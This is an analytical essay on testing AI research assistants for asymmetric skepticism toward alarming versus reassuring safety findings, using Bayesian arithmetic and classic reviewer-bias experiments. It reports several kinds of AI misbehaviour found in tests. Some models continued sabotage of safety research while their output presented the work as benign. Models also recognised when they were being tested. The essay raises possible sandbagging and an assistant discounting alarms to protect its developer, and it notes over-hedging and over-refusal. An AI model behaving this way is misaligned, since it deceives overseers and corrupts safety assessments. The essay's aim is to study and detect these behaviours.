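# Testing AI assistants for asymmetric skepticism toward alarming and reassuring evidence

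## What asymmetric skepticism is, and why it matters in a research assistant

Asymmetric skepticism means doubting findings that point in one direction more than equally strong findings that point in the other. For example, an AI safety researcher might give an AI assistant two evaluations of the same language model and ask for a summary. One study found that the model deceived its users, and the other found no deception. The studies are about equally good, with similar samples, controls and gaps in the write-up. The assistant may be showing asymmetric skepticism if its summary lists five weaknesses of the study that found deception and one weakness of the study that found none.

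All six criticisms may be correct. A reader who has only the summary will still conclude that the evidence for deception is shaky and the evidence against it is solid, and can't tell that the assistant looked harder at one study than at the other. A single summary like this proves little, since someone unbiased can also have reasons to doubt one result more. A test should check whether the imbalance recurs in the same direction when neither the studies nor background knowledge justifies it.

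### Where assistants already judge safety evidence

Developers of AI models now give much of this work to the models themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a "system card" with each release that describes the tests it ran at length. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review of its alignment section, which covers whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, wrote the review. Anthropic gave it a near-final draft and access to many internal discussion channels, and asked it to compare the two. Mythos 5 found no misrepresentation of the internal findings it checked, but it flagged two main shortfalls. The draft left out signs that when Opus 5 directs other AI agents, it can pass their claims on to users without verifying them. The draft also understated internal measurements of confident claims that Opus 5 later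 retracted. Anthropic revised the draft.

Both shortfalls are omitted concerns. This may accurately reflect the draft. The prompt may also have influenced the result, since it asked about misrepresentations in general and omitted concerns in particular, but not specifically about exaggerated concerns. One review is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Models also summarise and grade evidence in bulk. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, Anthropic used the older Opus 4.7 to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers reviewed summaries and related transcripts, but nobody reads that much text in full, so a small bias in the rating model could affect the published findings. Adding a second model helps little if it has the same bias. The LessWrong post *Construct validity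 of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about the whole assessment, because the evaluators come largely from one model family and their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

People can add their own asymmetry when they check a model's verdicts. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests in which the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, placed models in 297 scenarios as research agents inside AI companies. A language model graded the transcripts, with human review. Where the grader reported sabotage in the unprompted tests, staff checked by hand and attributed the verdicts to grader error. The institute's summary mentions this recheck only for the non-zero rates. Rereading only the flagged transcripts removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases. It may still be a sensible use of time, since there are few flagged transcripts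 and many cleared ones.

Errors in such work are hard to catch afterwards. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Deciding what a paper implies is a fuzzy task and can easily be hard to supervise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice, and that assistants with the same weights and training data will tend to repeat them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for the general danger that tools will steer their users' thinking away from the truth without anyone detecting it.

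Some safety work can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. The paper lists as a limitation that the results may not carry over to open-ended research, where an assistant's judgment of evidence matters most.

### Alarming and reassuring findings

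A finding is alarming if it raises the probability of a stated harm and reassuring if it lowers that probability. The same finding can be alarming about one harm and reassuring about another.

A low score on a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is reassuring about that ability. It is also mildly alarming about whether the model hides its abilities from testers, because a model that did so would score low too. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, takes seriously the possibility that a model might underperform on purpose, for instance to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

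*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* gives a less dramatic example. On a standard test of social bias, accuracy on the answerable questions fell across recent model versions from 88% to 81% to 72%. When Opus 4.8 got one wrong, it almost always answered that the matter could not be determined, even where the text plainly gave the answer. Its bias scores stayed close to zero, which is reassuring about stereotyping, but the errors are slightly alarming because the model may be withholding information. Anthropic regards the pattern as harmless over-caution, and the post broadly agrees.

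So anyone who tests an assistant has to specify the claim before calling a result alarming or reassuring. Otherwise one coder could count an objection to a study as doubt about an alarming result, while another counts the same objection as doubt about a reassuring one.

### How far a finding should move a reader

A fair reader starts from a prior, the probability given to a claim before the evidence at hand is seen. The evidence then has a strength, which the likelihood ratio expresses: how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, joins the two most simply when the probabilities take the form of odds:

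odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% probability that a model deceives its users, which is odds of 1 to 4. An evaluation detects deception in 80% of models that deceive and wrongly reports it in 20% of models that do not. If it reports deception, the likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 4 and the probability rises to 50%. If it reports no deception, the likelihood ratio is 20/80 = 1/4, so the odds become 1 to 16 and the probability falls to about 6%. The two results are equally strong evidence because each changes the odds by a factor of four, even though the first moves the probability by 30 percentage points and the second by 14.

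Now suppose that some deceptive models recognise the test and behave well during it, so that 60% of deceptive models pass. Honest models still pass 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is 60/80 = 3/4, so the reader should lower the estimated probability of deception only from 20% to about 16%. The clean result is now much weaker evidence of honesty, even though the sample size and statistics are the same as before.

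A similar issue arose when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning its power to detect bad behaviour that is present. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Doubting a reassuring finding for such reasons is not by itself a sign of bias, because the doubt is about the likelihood ratio. "Equally strong" in the definition of asymmetric skepticism therefore has to mean equally strong as evidence. The two studies in the summary example are known only to be equally well made, which is not quite enough.

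### What a tilt in judgment is easily mistaken for

Testing for asymmetric skepticism means detecting a directional bias, which is a tilt toward one conclusion that remains after accounting for priors, evidence strength and source reliability. Several other habits can produce the same lopsided summary or lead a reader to suspect this bias.

An assistant may be cautious about everything. According to Anthropic, pilot users of early versions of Opus 4.8 complained of excessive hedging. A uniformly cautious assistant would find five weaknesses in the study that found deception and five in the study that found none. Its summaries would be tiresome, but they would not favour either study. A test of general vigilance therefore does not show whether an assistant treats alarming and reassuring evidence equally. Anthropic gave Opus 5 data-analysis tasks with planted flaws, such as missing values,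 and the model flagged a problem in every instance. The published scores pool all the datasets, so they cannot show whether the model would scrutinise alarming and reassuring results equally in a harder case.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, also produces lopsided reviews, but the user's opinion determines which side they favor. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), 14 language models answered questions about cancer treatment across 1,272 conversations. When the question included a belief that contradicted the evidence, 14.4% of responses were unsafe, compared with 5.1% when it did not. For the same reason, a researcher who mentions that the deception result looks dubious may get five objections to it. A tester can check for this by reversing the user's stated opinion and seeing whether the assistant then objects to the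 other side.

Leaving the opinion out of the last message may not be enough, because earlier messages can carry it. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes a loop in which a researcher suggests a tentative premise, the model elaborates on it, and the researcher's next prompt treats the elaboration as established. Starting a new conversation avoids this. The reputation of a study's source can also mislead. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports that an AI referee scored identical papers 0.25 points higher on average when told that they came from a "world-leading lab", and lowered scores by considerably more when told that they came from a "lesser-known institution". If most of the reassuring findings in a test set came from famous laboratories and most of the alarming ones from lesser-known institutions, this preference would look like skepticism toward alarming evidence.

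Deliberate sabotage differs from all of these because it involves a hidden aim. The AI Security Institute found no spontaneous sabotage in the models it tested. In a harder test, where models took over a task in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time. In later results from the institute, which Anthropic reproduces, the rate was 13.6% for Mythos 5 and 0.1% (2 of 1,482 samples) for Opus 5. The institute treats its figures with caution because every model could tell the test scenarios from real deployment data when asked to.

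An assistant can be asymmetrically skeptical without intending sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and argue that systematic errors alone could make a safety assessment convincing and wrong. Sabotage and asymmetric skepticism may also leave different traces. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning discussed the sabotage while its output presented the work as benign. An assistant that was only asymmetrically skeptical would probably show no such mismatch. Its reasoning would contain the same five objections as its summary and overlook the same faults in the other study, so a monitor that looks for concealed intentions would find nothing.

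A strong prior is harder to rule out as the explanation for asymmetric skepticism. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent whose reading of the evidence leans toward its prior beliefs, which can be sound Bayesian practice, from one whose analysis serves to protect those beliefs. Both can reach the same conclusion from the same report, and in many settings a tester can't tell them apart by the conclusion alone.

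### Which way the tilt could run, and what it costs

Asymmetric skepticism can run in either direction. An assistant might protect its developer's reputation, or its own, by criticising alarming studies more harshly than reassuring ones. Another might have learned in training that worry is the safe answer, and so accept weak alarming studies. Both are plausible, so a test has to be able to detect either.

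Too much doubt about alarms leads to missed hazards. In most fields later work corrects such an error, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks safe feedback of this kind, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the mistake. Alarming evidence can change official risk ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the alignment risk of catastrophic harm as "low", up from "very low" in earlier assessments, and cites greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An assistant that habitually explained such incidents away would delay or prevent this kind of change.

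Too little doubt about alarms leads to false alarms, which waste research time, delay useful systems and block harmless work. Developers sometimes accept these problems knowingly. According to the same Anthropic document, the filters on Fable 5.1 have a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and will continue to stop some benign requests. An assistant that doubts alarming evidence too little causes similar problems without anyone having decided to accept them.

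When a missed hazard would be worse than a false alarm, the decision-maker should account for that difference in choosing whether to act, and the assistant should not also build it into its estimate of the probability of harm. If a precaution would fully avert the harm, it is worth taking when the probability of harm exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a missed hazard. If M is nine times F, the threshold is 10%, which already allows for the worse outcome. If the assistant has also raised its estimate from 5% to 15% to be on the safe side, the difference is counted twice, and the decision-maker takes a precaution that isn't worth taking.

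### The scrutiny gap

A tester can measure asymmetric skepticism with a matched pair of reports that are identical in method, numbers and wording except for the direction of the result. The assistant rates the quality of each version in a separate conversation. The scrutiny gap is the reassuring version's rating minus the alarming version's rating. If the reassuring version gets 7 out of 10 and the alarming version gets 5, the gap is +2, which means the assistant doubts alarming results more. A negative gap means it doubts reassuring results more. If the tester counts the weaknesses the assistant lists instead, a higher count for the alarming version corresponds to a positive gap, because more weaknesses mean a lower rating.

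Evidence on the gap comes from experiments that showed human reviewers reversed results, measurements of how models lean before they read a study, and matched pairs. No published experiment appears to have tested an AI assistant with exactly this kind of pair, matching an alarming safety finding with a reassuring one. Other evidence comes from agents that analyse identical data under different labels, shifts in stated confidence, and backtests, which compare judgments based on the evidence available at an earlier date with what researchers later established.

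## When an unbiased reader should doubt one result more

A scrutiny gap does not prove that an assistant is biased. A reader with no preference between two conclusions can have good reason to trust one of two studies with identical methods more than the other, because a study's result is evidence about whether the study worked. An adult whose bathroom scale reads 20 kg has a reason to suspect the scale that they wouldn't have if it read 70 kg.

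### Identical methods, unequal trust

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability. A study of the model is either reliable, and right 90% of the time, or worthless, and right 50% of the time. The reader can't tell which from the description of the methods, so they give each possibility a 50% chance.

If 1,000 such studies each test a different model, and 100 of the models are dangerous, the 500 reliable studies cover 50 dangerous models and 450 harmless ones. They give alarming results for 45 of the dangerous models and, wrongly, for 45 of the harmless ones, which makes 90 alarming results and 410 reassuring ones. The 500 worthless studies produce 250 of each. Reliable studies account for 90 of the 340 alarming results (26%) and 410 of the 660 reassuring ones (62%). The reader should therefore trust the reassuring study much more, even though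 the two studies' methods don't distinguish them.

In general, let p be the prior probability of danger, a the accuracy of a reliable study, and r the probability, before anyone sees the result, that the study is reliable. A reliable study gives an alarming result with probability

q = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

and Bayes' rule then gives

P(reliable, after an alarming result) = r × q / (r × q + (1 − r) / 2)

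P(reliable, after a reassuring result) = r × (1 − q) / (r × (1 − q) + (1 − r) / 2)

In the example, q is 18%. If the reader's quality rating is the probability that the study is reliable, the scrutiny gap depends on the prior as follows.

| Prior probability of danger | Reliable, after an alarming result | Reliable, after a reassuring result | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 62% | +36 |
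| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 62% | 26% | −36 |

The two ratings are equal only when q is one half, meaning that a reliable study is equally likely to come out alarming or reassuring. For any accuracy above 50%, this happens only when the prior is 50%. If an assistant thinks danger and safety are equally likely but still rates the alarming version lower, the gap indicates directional bias, because the prior can't explain it.

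Equal ratings can also reflect bias. An assistant that thinks danger is 90% likely should trust the alarming study more than the reassuring one, so equal ratings would need an explanation. The assistant might have rated only the studies' methods, or it might be doubting alarming results more than its beliefs justify.

### Known error rates

The zero gap at 50% assumes that careless studies err equally often in each direction. If they instead come out alarming 70% of the time, perhaps because an automated grader mistakes role-play for deception, then at a prior of 50% the reader should think an alarming study reliable with probability 42% and a reassuring one with probability 63%. That 21-point gap involves no bias. If careless studies come out alarming only 30% of the time, the two probabilities swap. A tester who wants to use the 50% prediction needs material in which errors are equally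 likely in both directions, or has to calculate the gap an unbiased reader would show and subtract it.

Error rates also affect how much a finding should change a reader's mind. If a detector catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, an alarming result multiplies the odds of harm by 90/30 = 3, and a reassuring result divides them by 70/10 = 7. An unbiased reader should therefore update more on the reassuring result. The opposite is true of the earlier evaluation that some deceptive models recognise, where failing doubles the odds of deception and passing divides them by only 4/3.

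This defence needs a measured error rate, or at least an argument for one. If an assistant says that evaluations like this one often raise false alarms, but gives no figure and doesn't ask how often they miss real cases, it has not yet given a reason to doubt the alarming result more than the reassuring one.

### Sources with a motive

A source that wants to persuade the reader may choose which evidence to show. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) discusses a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. The testimony points weakly toward guilt, but it can lower a juror's belief in guilt because the juror can reason that a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have used it.

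The arithmetic for safety studies is similar. In the earlier example, 80% of deceptive models fail the evaluation and 80% of honest models pass, so a pass reported by a neutral tester divides the odds of deception by four. If a developer can run the evaluation three times, with independent outcomes, and publishes a pass whenever it gets at least one, a deceptive model gets a published pass 49% of the time and an honest model 99% of the time. The published pass then only halves the odds. The developer publishes a failure only if all three runs fail, which happens to 51% of deceptive models and fewer than 1% of honest ones, so a published failure multiplies the odds by 64. A reader who knows of the practice should give the developer's alarming result far more weight than its reassuring one. If an organisation gains from alarms and publishes the worst of three runs, the same calculation shows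 that its reassuring result deserves more weight.

Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether a result that supports a scientist's own theory carries the same weight as one that refutes it. By the reasoning above, the supporting result carries less weight if the scientist would have been slower to publish a refutation.

Distrust of a source seems to justify doubting only the claims that depend on its honesty. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, discuss an experiment in which people judged a lawsuit against an investor who had posted a damaging message about a company online. People who had read that he was dishonest tended to reject his position on all six disputed issues, including whether a message on a bulletin board is more like a newspaper article or a telephone call. Jern and colleagues defend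 this on the grounds that dishonest people tend to make untrue statements. That defence seems weak for the bulletin board question, which people can consider without trusting the investor. Likewise, a developer's motive is a reason to ask about unpublished runs, but not to think a sample of 2,000 is small.

### Unequal costs of error

Gerber and Green's *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (1999) separates beliefs about what is true from preferences, which are what someone likes or dislikes. Two voters who start with the same beliefs may both accept studies finding that capital punishment deters murder and that courts sometimes execute innocent people. They can still move apart on the policy because one cares more about wrongful executions and the other about the murder rate. Their disagreement is not evidence that either misread the studies.

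Like preferences, the relative severity of a false alarm (F) and a missed danger (M) should not affect a reader's estimate of the probability of harm. It changes only how high that probability must be to justify a precaution, which is F / (F + M). In the example with the 10% prior, the probability of danger is 21% after an alarming study and 4.5% after a reassuring one, however bad each error would be.

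However, the harm from each kind of error can justify checking one finding more than the other, because checking is only useful if it could change the decision. Suppose a missed hazard is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the reader should take the precaution when the probability of a hazard is above 20%. After an alarming study, the probability is 21% and the reader would take the precaution. A second, independent study of the same kind could be reassuring, which would return the probability to 10% and reverse the decision. After a reassuring study, a second study could at most raise the probability to 10%, and the decision would stand. Only the alarming finding is therefore worth repeating. If a missed hazard is twelve times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 8%, and only the reassuring finding is worth repeating.

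A fair assistant may check one study more closely, and list more of its weaknesses, because being wrong about its finding would do more harm. The assistant makes a mistake if it lowers its confidence in the finding for that reason alone, before the extra checks have turned up a problem. It also makes a mistake if it treats the other study's shorter list of faults as a sign of quality when it never looked for faults there.

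### Whether a prior may enter a judgment of quality

In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) found that graduate students and practising scientists rated research reports higher when the reports agreed with their existing beliefs. Whether this was wrong is disputed. Jern and colleagues describe a general consensus that such ratings can be rational, citing Koehler as well as Gerber and Green.

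Gerber and Green give the example of a manager who has doubts about an employee, reviews a year of his work, speaks to a dozen co-workers and concludes that he is doing a bad job. One last co-worker then calls him very capable. Nothing marks this report as less reliable than the other twelve. They argue that the manager should still think it is probably mistaken, either because this co-worker is a bad judge of people or because he saw the employee on an unusually good day.

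They also show that doubt of this kind has a limit. In their model the reader has an estimate with some uncertainty, and a new finding contains some noise:

new estimate = old estimate + (finding − old estimate) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

Here σ₀² is the variance of the reader's prior and σ₁² is the variance of the finding. Suppose a reader believes that a model deceives users in 2% of conversations, a study finds 12%, and the study's variance is nine times that of the prior. The fraction σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²) is then one tenth, so the reader should move a tenth of the way from 2% to 12%, which gives a new estimate of 3%. The reader may fairly call the 12% unconvincing, but staying at 2% because the study has faults is more skeptical than the formula allows.

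For this reason, Gerber and Green hold that ratings of an argument's credibility can't settle whether learning is biased, and that a compelling test has to measure the change in belief. *Bayesian or biased?*, a study of political beliefs, likewise lists as a weakness of earlier experiments that they relied on people's judgments of new information instead of their beliefs after reading it.

The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how group values shape beliefs about risk, argues, however, that priors should not affect the likelihood ratio. It says that someone who weighs evidence using both priors and valid criteria will eventually reach more accurate beliefs, but more slowly than someone whose criteria are independent of priors.

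The reliability example shows how both sides can be right. Before any result is in, the study has a 50% chance of being reliable, so it comes out alarming for 70% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. An alarming result therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3, and a reassuring result divides them by 7/3. The log-odds shift equally in both directions, even though the reader ends up giving one study a 26% chance of being reliable and the other a 62% chance.

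The reader would be wrong to use those two figures to weigh the evidence again. With reliability at 26%, the alarming result seems to multiply the odds of danger by only 1.5, and with reliability at 62%, the reassuring result seems to divide them by 3. Using these numbers counts the low prior twice, once in the reliability rating and once in the odds. The probability of danger would then be 15% after the alarming result, when it should be 21%, and 3.6% after the reassuring result, when it should be 4.5%. An assistant could easily make this mistake, because discounting a study that looks unreliable sounds like good practice.

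Before reading a study, a reader should expect their estimate of the probability of danger to stay the same on average. In the example, an alarming result comes up 34% of the time, and the average is 0.34 × 21% + 0.66 × 4.5%, or the original 10%. A reader who mistakenly counts the prior twice averages about 7%, so they can expect the next study to lower their estimate before they know anything about it.

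Jern and colleagues go further than Gerber and Green and argue that background beliefs may sometimes change the likelihood ratio. In their example, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks it only 20% likely that most experts agree with her. She also assumes that studies tend to find the truth when the experts are right but are equally likely to support either side when the experts are wrong, because researchers lean toward what they expect. Alice then reads one study that supports deterrence and one that contradicts it. Conflicting results are more likely if the experts are wrong, and if they are wrong, deterrence is probably real. With the paper's probabilities, her confidence rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob, whose beliefs are the reverse of hers, goes from 20% to about 12% after reading the same studies.

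Alice's likelihood ratio for the pair of studies is about 1.8, and it depends on what she believes about experts and how studies come out. She does not count anything twice, because the ratio does not depend on her 80% confidence in deterrence. In an example this simple, it seems right to weigh evidence using beliefs about how a field produces its results, but not using the probability of the claim being tested. An assistant that thinks most safety researchers are wrongly complacent, or wrongly alarmed, could respond to mixed evidence as Alice does.

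Jern and colleagues also tested whether people reason this way when they have no preferred outcome. They recruited 417 people online, showed them how common four invented diseases were, and then gave them two conflicting test results for a patient. In the version where participants had to say which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain of their first diagnosis when Bayes' rule recommended it, compared with 22% in a control group whose tests gave no reason to change. When Bayes' rule recommended less certainty, 63% became less certain, compared with 39% in the control group. Many participants didn't follow Bayes' rule, but the disease frequencies alone led some to discount a test that conflicted with their first diagnosis.

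On this account, it is still irrational to judge a study probably spurious and then ignore it completely, as if the small chance that it is right were zero. It is also irrational to become more confident whatever the result. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin gives red, black or green. An assistant would do the same if it took a passed evaluation as proof that a model is safe, and a failed one as proof that the evaluations work and the model is therefore being managed responsibly.

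### When a motive and a prior produce the same answers

If background beliefs can justify doubting one result more than another, a tester may be unable to tell a justified reader from a motivated one. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proves this for one natural model of motivated belief. For every person in the model who wants a certain conclusion, there is a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person without that motive who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. Little formalized the argument further in 2025, and Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, base their experiments on that work.

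For example, suppose the evidence available to assistant A supports a 50% probability of danger, but A is biased toward answering that things are safe and always divides the odds of danger by nine before it answers. Assistant B has no such bias and a prior of 10%. Before any study, both answer 10%. Then an alarming study arrives with a likelihood ratio of 4. Without the bias, A's odds would be 4 to 1, so it reports 4 to 9. B multiplies its prior odds of 1 to 9 by 4 and also reports 4 to 9. Both answer 31%, and they will agree after every later study as well.

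Little concludes that comparing how people with different priors respond to information has "no diagnostic value" for detecting motivated reasoning. In *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2022) similarly find that motivated voters correspond to Bayesian voters with other preferences or information.

The argument also weakens evidence of fairness. Gerber and Green compared yearly changes in approval of the American president from 1953 to 1988 and found that the changes among Democrats and Republicans correlated at 0.77. They took this as a sign that partisans do not filter out bad news. But a constant motive, like A's division by nine, leaves every log-odds shift unchanged, so the two groups would move in parallel with or without it. Similarly, an assistant that moves equally far after alarming and reassuring studies may still give answers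 that lean one way.

Unequal movement is also ambiguous. Suppose an assistant doubles the odds of danger after an alarming study but divides them by four after a matching reassuring one. Its prior can't explain the difference, because a prior doesn't change the likelihood ratio, but its beliefs about the test's error rates can. If the assistant thinks the test catches 86% of harmful models and wrongly flags 43% of harmless ones, those factors are correct. Little and Nunnari make the general point that nobody can judge an update from the beliefs before and after it without knowing how the reader interprets the information. A tester therefore has to fix both the prior and the error rates before calling any imbalance a bias.

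The equivalence limits only certain comparisons. Little and Nunnari vary the order in which people receive information, which should not affect a Bayesian's final belief. In one experiment, people learned which party's politicians endorsed a ballot proposition either before or after reading reasons for and against it, and the order had no detectable effect. In another, people had to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, support for the proposition was about 7% higher among those who argued for it than among those who argued against it. When they learned their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. An assistant asked to write the case for releasing a model, and only then given the studies, might be in a similar position to the people who learned their side beforehand.

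In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that scholars now mostly agree that a test can succeed only if the experimenter manipulates the motive itself, and argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly. The motive may be easier to manipulate in an assistant than in a voter, since a tester can rewrite the assistant's instructions and start again. It is harder to know whether the new instructions change only the motive or also what the assistant takes to be true.

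### When the prior is itself the product of bias

The analysis so far takes the prior as given, but a prior can itself result from biased reading. Suppose an assistant starts at 50% and reads four earlier studies, two alarming and two reassuring, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 in its own direction. A fair reader ends at 50%, but an assistant that dismisses both alarming studies ends at 6%. Even if the assistant follows Bayes' rule perfectly from then on, a fifth study that is alarming and equally strong moves it only to 20%, while the fair reader moves to 80%. The assistant will also think the fifth study is probably unreliable, which is the correct conclusion for a reader with a 6% prior under the formula at the start of this section.

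This assistant would pass a test that measured only updating. It shifts its log-odds equally in both directions, and its scrutiny gap is zero when the tester supplies a claim with a stated prior of 50%. Yet its conclusions about real models are far too reassuring. An assistant that dismissed the two reassuring studies instead would start from a prior of 94% and also pass.

Not seeing some of the evidence can also skew a reader's prior. Gerber and Green's model of a biased voter treats ignoring bad news and avoiding it as mathematically equivalent, because both give bad news too little weight. Little and Nunnari add that selective searching can distort beliefs even if a person correctly processes everything they find. A language model's training text, which it does not choose, may contain many more rebuttals of alarming studies than of reassuring ones, or the reverse.

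The distortion can also be in a belief other than the one that matters most. Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, models people who care about one conclusion and bend other beliefs, such as how accurate a test is, to fit it. An assistant that leans toward concluding that things are safe might thus report an honest-looking 50% prior on danger but an inflated false-alarm rate for the evaluation, which would then justify every doubt it has about the alarming result.

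Background beliefs don't fully justify asymmetric skepticism. According to *Polarization and disagreement*, an essay from CAS LMU, a research centre at LMU Munich, background beliefs should influence how people take up evidence, but undue influence is bias. A tester has to look beyond the assistant's own answers to decide whether the influence is undue. For example, if 30 of 100 comparable models turned out to have the dangerous ability, the assistant would need a specific reason to start with a 6% or 94% probability that another such model has it.

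## Experiments in which human reviewers saw results reversed

Psychologists have looked for asymmetric skepticism in people since the 1970s. A common method is to write two versions of a fictitious study, identical except for their opposite results, and have different readers rate each one. If the experimenter assigns the versions at random, a reliable difference in the ratings must come from the result. Most of these experiments don't establish whether the result justified that difference.

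### One manuscript, opposite results

For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) invited 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* to referee a short manuscript. The journal promoted behaviourist methods such as rewarding children for schoolwork. The manuscript described an invented experiment testing whether, as critics of those methods often claimed, children lose interest in an activity once the rewards for it stop.

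Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods. One group saw results in which the rewarded children stayed interested. A second group saw the same graph with two curves relabelled, so that the rewards appeared to reduce interest. This result is the alarming one because it suggests that a popular teaching method does harm. A third group saw no results. Mahoney scored the ratings from 0 to 6.

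| Measure | Rewards do no harm | No results shown | Rewards do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | none | 2.6 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Reviewers who noticed an error | 25% | 36% | 71% |

The scrutiny gap for the methods was +1.8, although both groups had read the same methods section. One reviewer of the reassuring version wrote, "A very fine study", while a reviewer of the alarming version wrote, "There are so many problems with this paper".

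The last row of the table comes from a mistake that Mahoney overlooked and that appeared in every version of the manuscript. It said that the experimenters had split eight children into threes, which is impossible, and then showed data for 12 children. Calculating from the percentages gives 3 of 12 reviewers who noticed the mistake in the reassuring version and 10 of 14 in the alarming one. People can reasonably disagree about whether a method deserves a 4 or a 2, but this error was a matter of fact.

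The group that saw no results serves as a baseline for telling extra doubt about one result from extra trust in the other. Its methods rating fell roughly midway between those of the other two groups. This is consistent with the reassuring result raising the rating and the alarming result lowering it, but the groups are too small to establish either effect. On scientific contribution and the recommendation, the group without results was about as generous as the group that saw the reassuring result, so only the alarming result seems to have changed those two ratings.

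Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs about rewards from their connection with the journal, without asking them. Behaviourists who had read a lot of research on rewards might have had good grounds to expect no harm, and so to doubt a study that found harm. Mahoney also had no comparison panel of psychologists who distrusted rewards. Such a panel might have produced a negative gap, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewers doubt alarming results in general.

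Two other groups read ambiguous results, which the discussion section interpreted as supporting the use of rewards for one group and as opposing it for the other. The interpretation made no reliable difference. Both groups rated the methods low (2.5 and 2.7) and mostly recommended rejection. Ambiguity alone can therefore lower a rating, so if the alarming studies in a test set had more ambiguous results than the reassuring ones, even an unbiased reader would rate them lower.

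A larger randomised trial took place at two orthopaedic journals in 2008 and 2009. The researchers wrote two versions of a fabricated clinical trial, one with a positive main result and one that found no difference, and planted errors in both. Of 238 reviewers, 210 returned a review. Publication was recommended by 97.3% of those who read the positive version and 80.0% of those who read the no-difference version. The methods sections were identical, but reviewers gave them an average score of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the no-difference version. They found an average of 0.41 planted errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. The methods scores differ by less than 10% and the error counts by a factor of two, so a tester who collected only ratings would have missed the larger part of the effect.

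This trial is less informative about alarms than Mahoney's experiment, because neither version reported a harm, the opposite of a benefit. Reviewers may also find positive results more worth publishing. Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results* describes a later, preregistered field experiment in which reviewers did prefer statistically significant results, but not by a huge margin. Discover adds that earlier studies of this kind had generally found larger effects. A tester who bases sample size on Mahoney's 1.8 points may therefore collect too little data.

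### Two camps and two methods

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes an experiment with 48 undergraduates who either supported or opposed capital punishment. Each student read two purported studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For half the students, the before-and-after study supported deterrence and the neighbouring-states study contradicted it. The other half saw the results reversed.

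Lord and colleagues report that students in both camps found the results and procedures that confirmed their own beliefs more convincing. The study paired each method with each result, so this difference can't be explained by one method being better. Recruiting both camps further improved on Mahoney's design because it showed that one group could doubt a result that the other trusted.

The ratings still don't establish bias. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment could be like the unbiased readers in the earlier reliability example, whose priors of 10% and 90% rightly led them to trust studies with opposite results.

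Lord and colleagues also reported that the two camps polarised, moving further apart after reading the same mixed evidence. This would be stronger evidence of bias than the ratings, because two equally strong studies with opposite results should cancel out, whatever the reader's prior on deterrence. The exception is a reader with special beliefs about how the field produces its results, like Alice in the example from Jern and colleagues.

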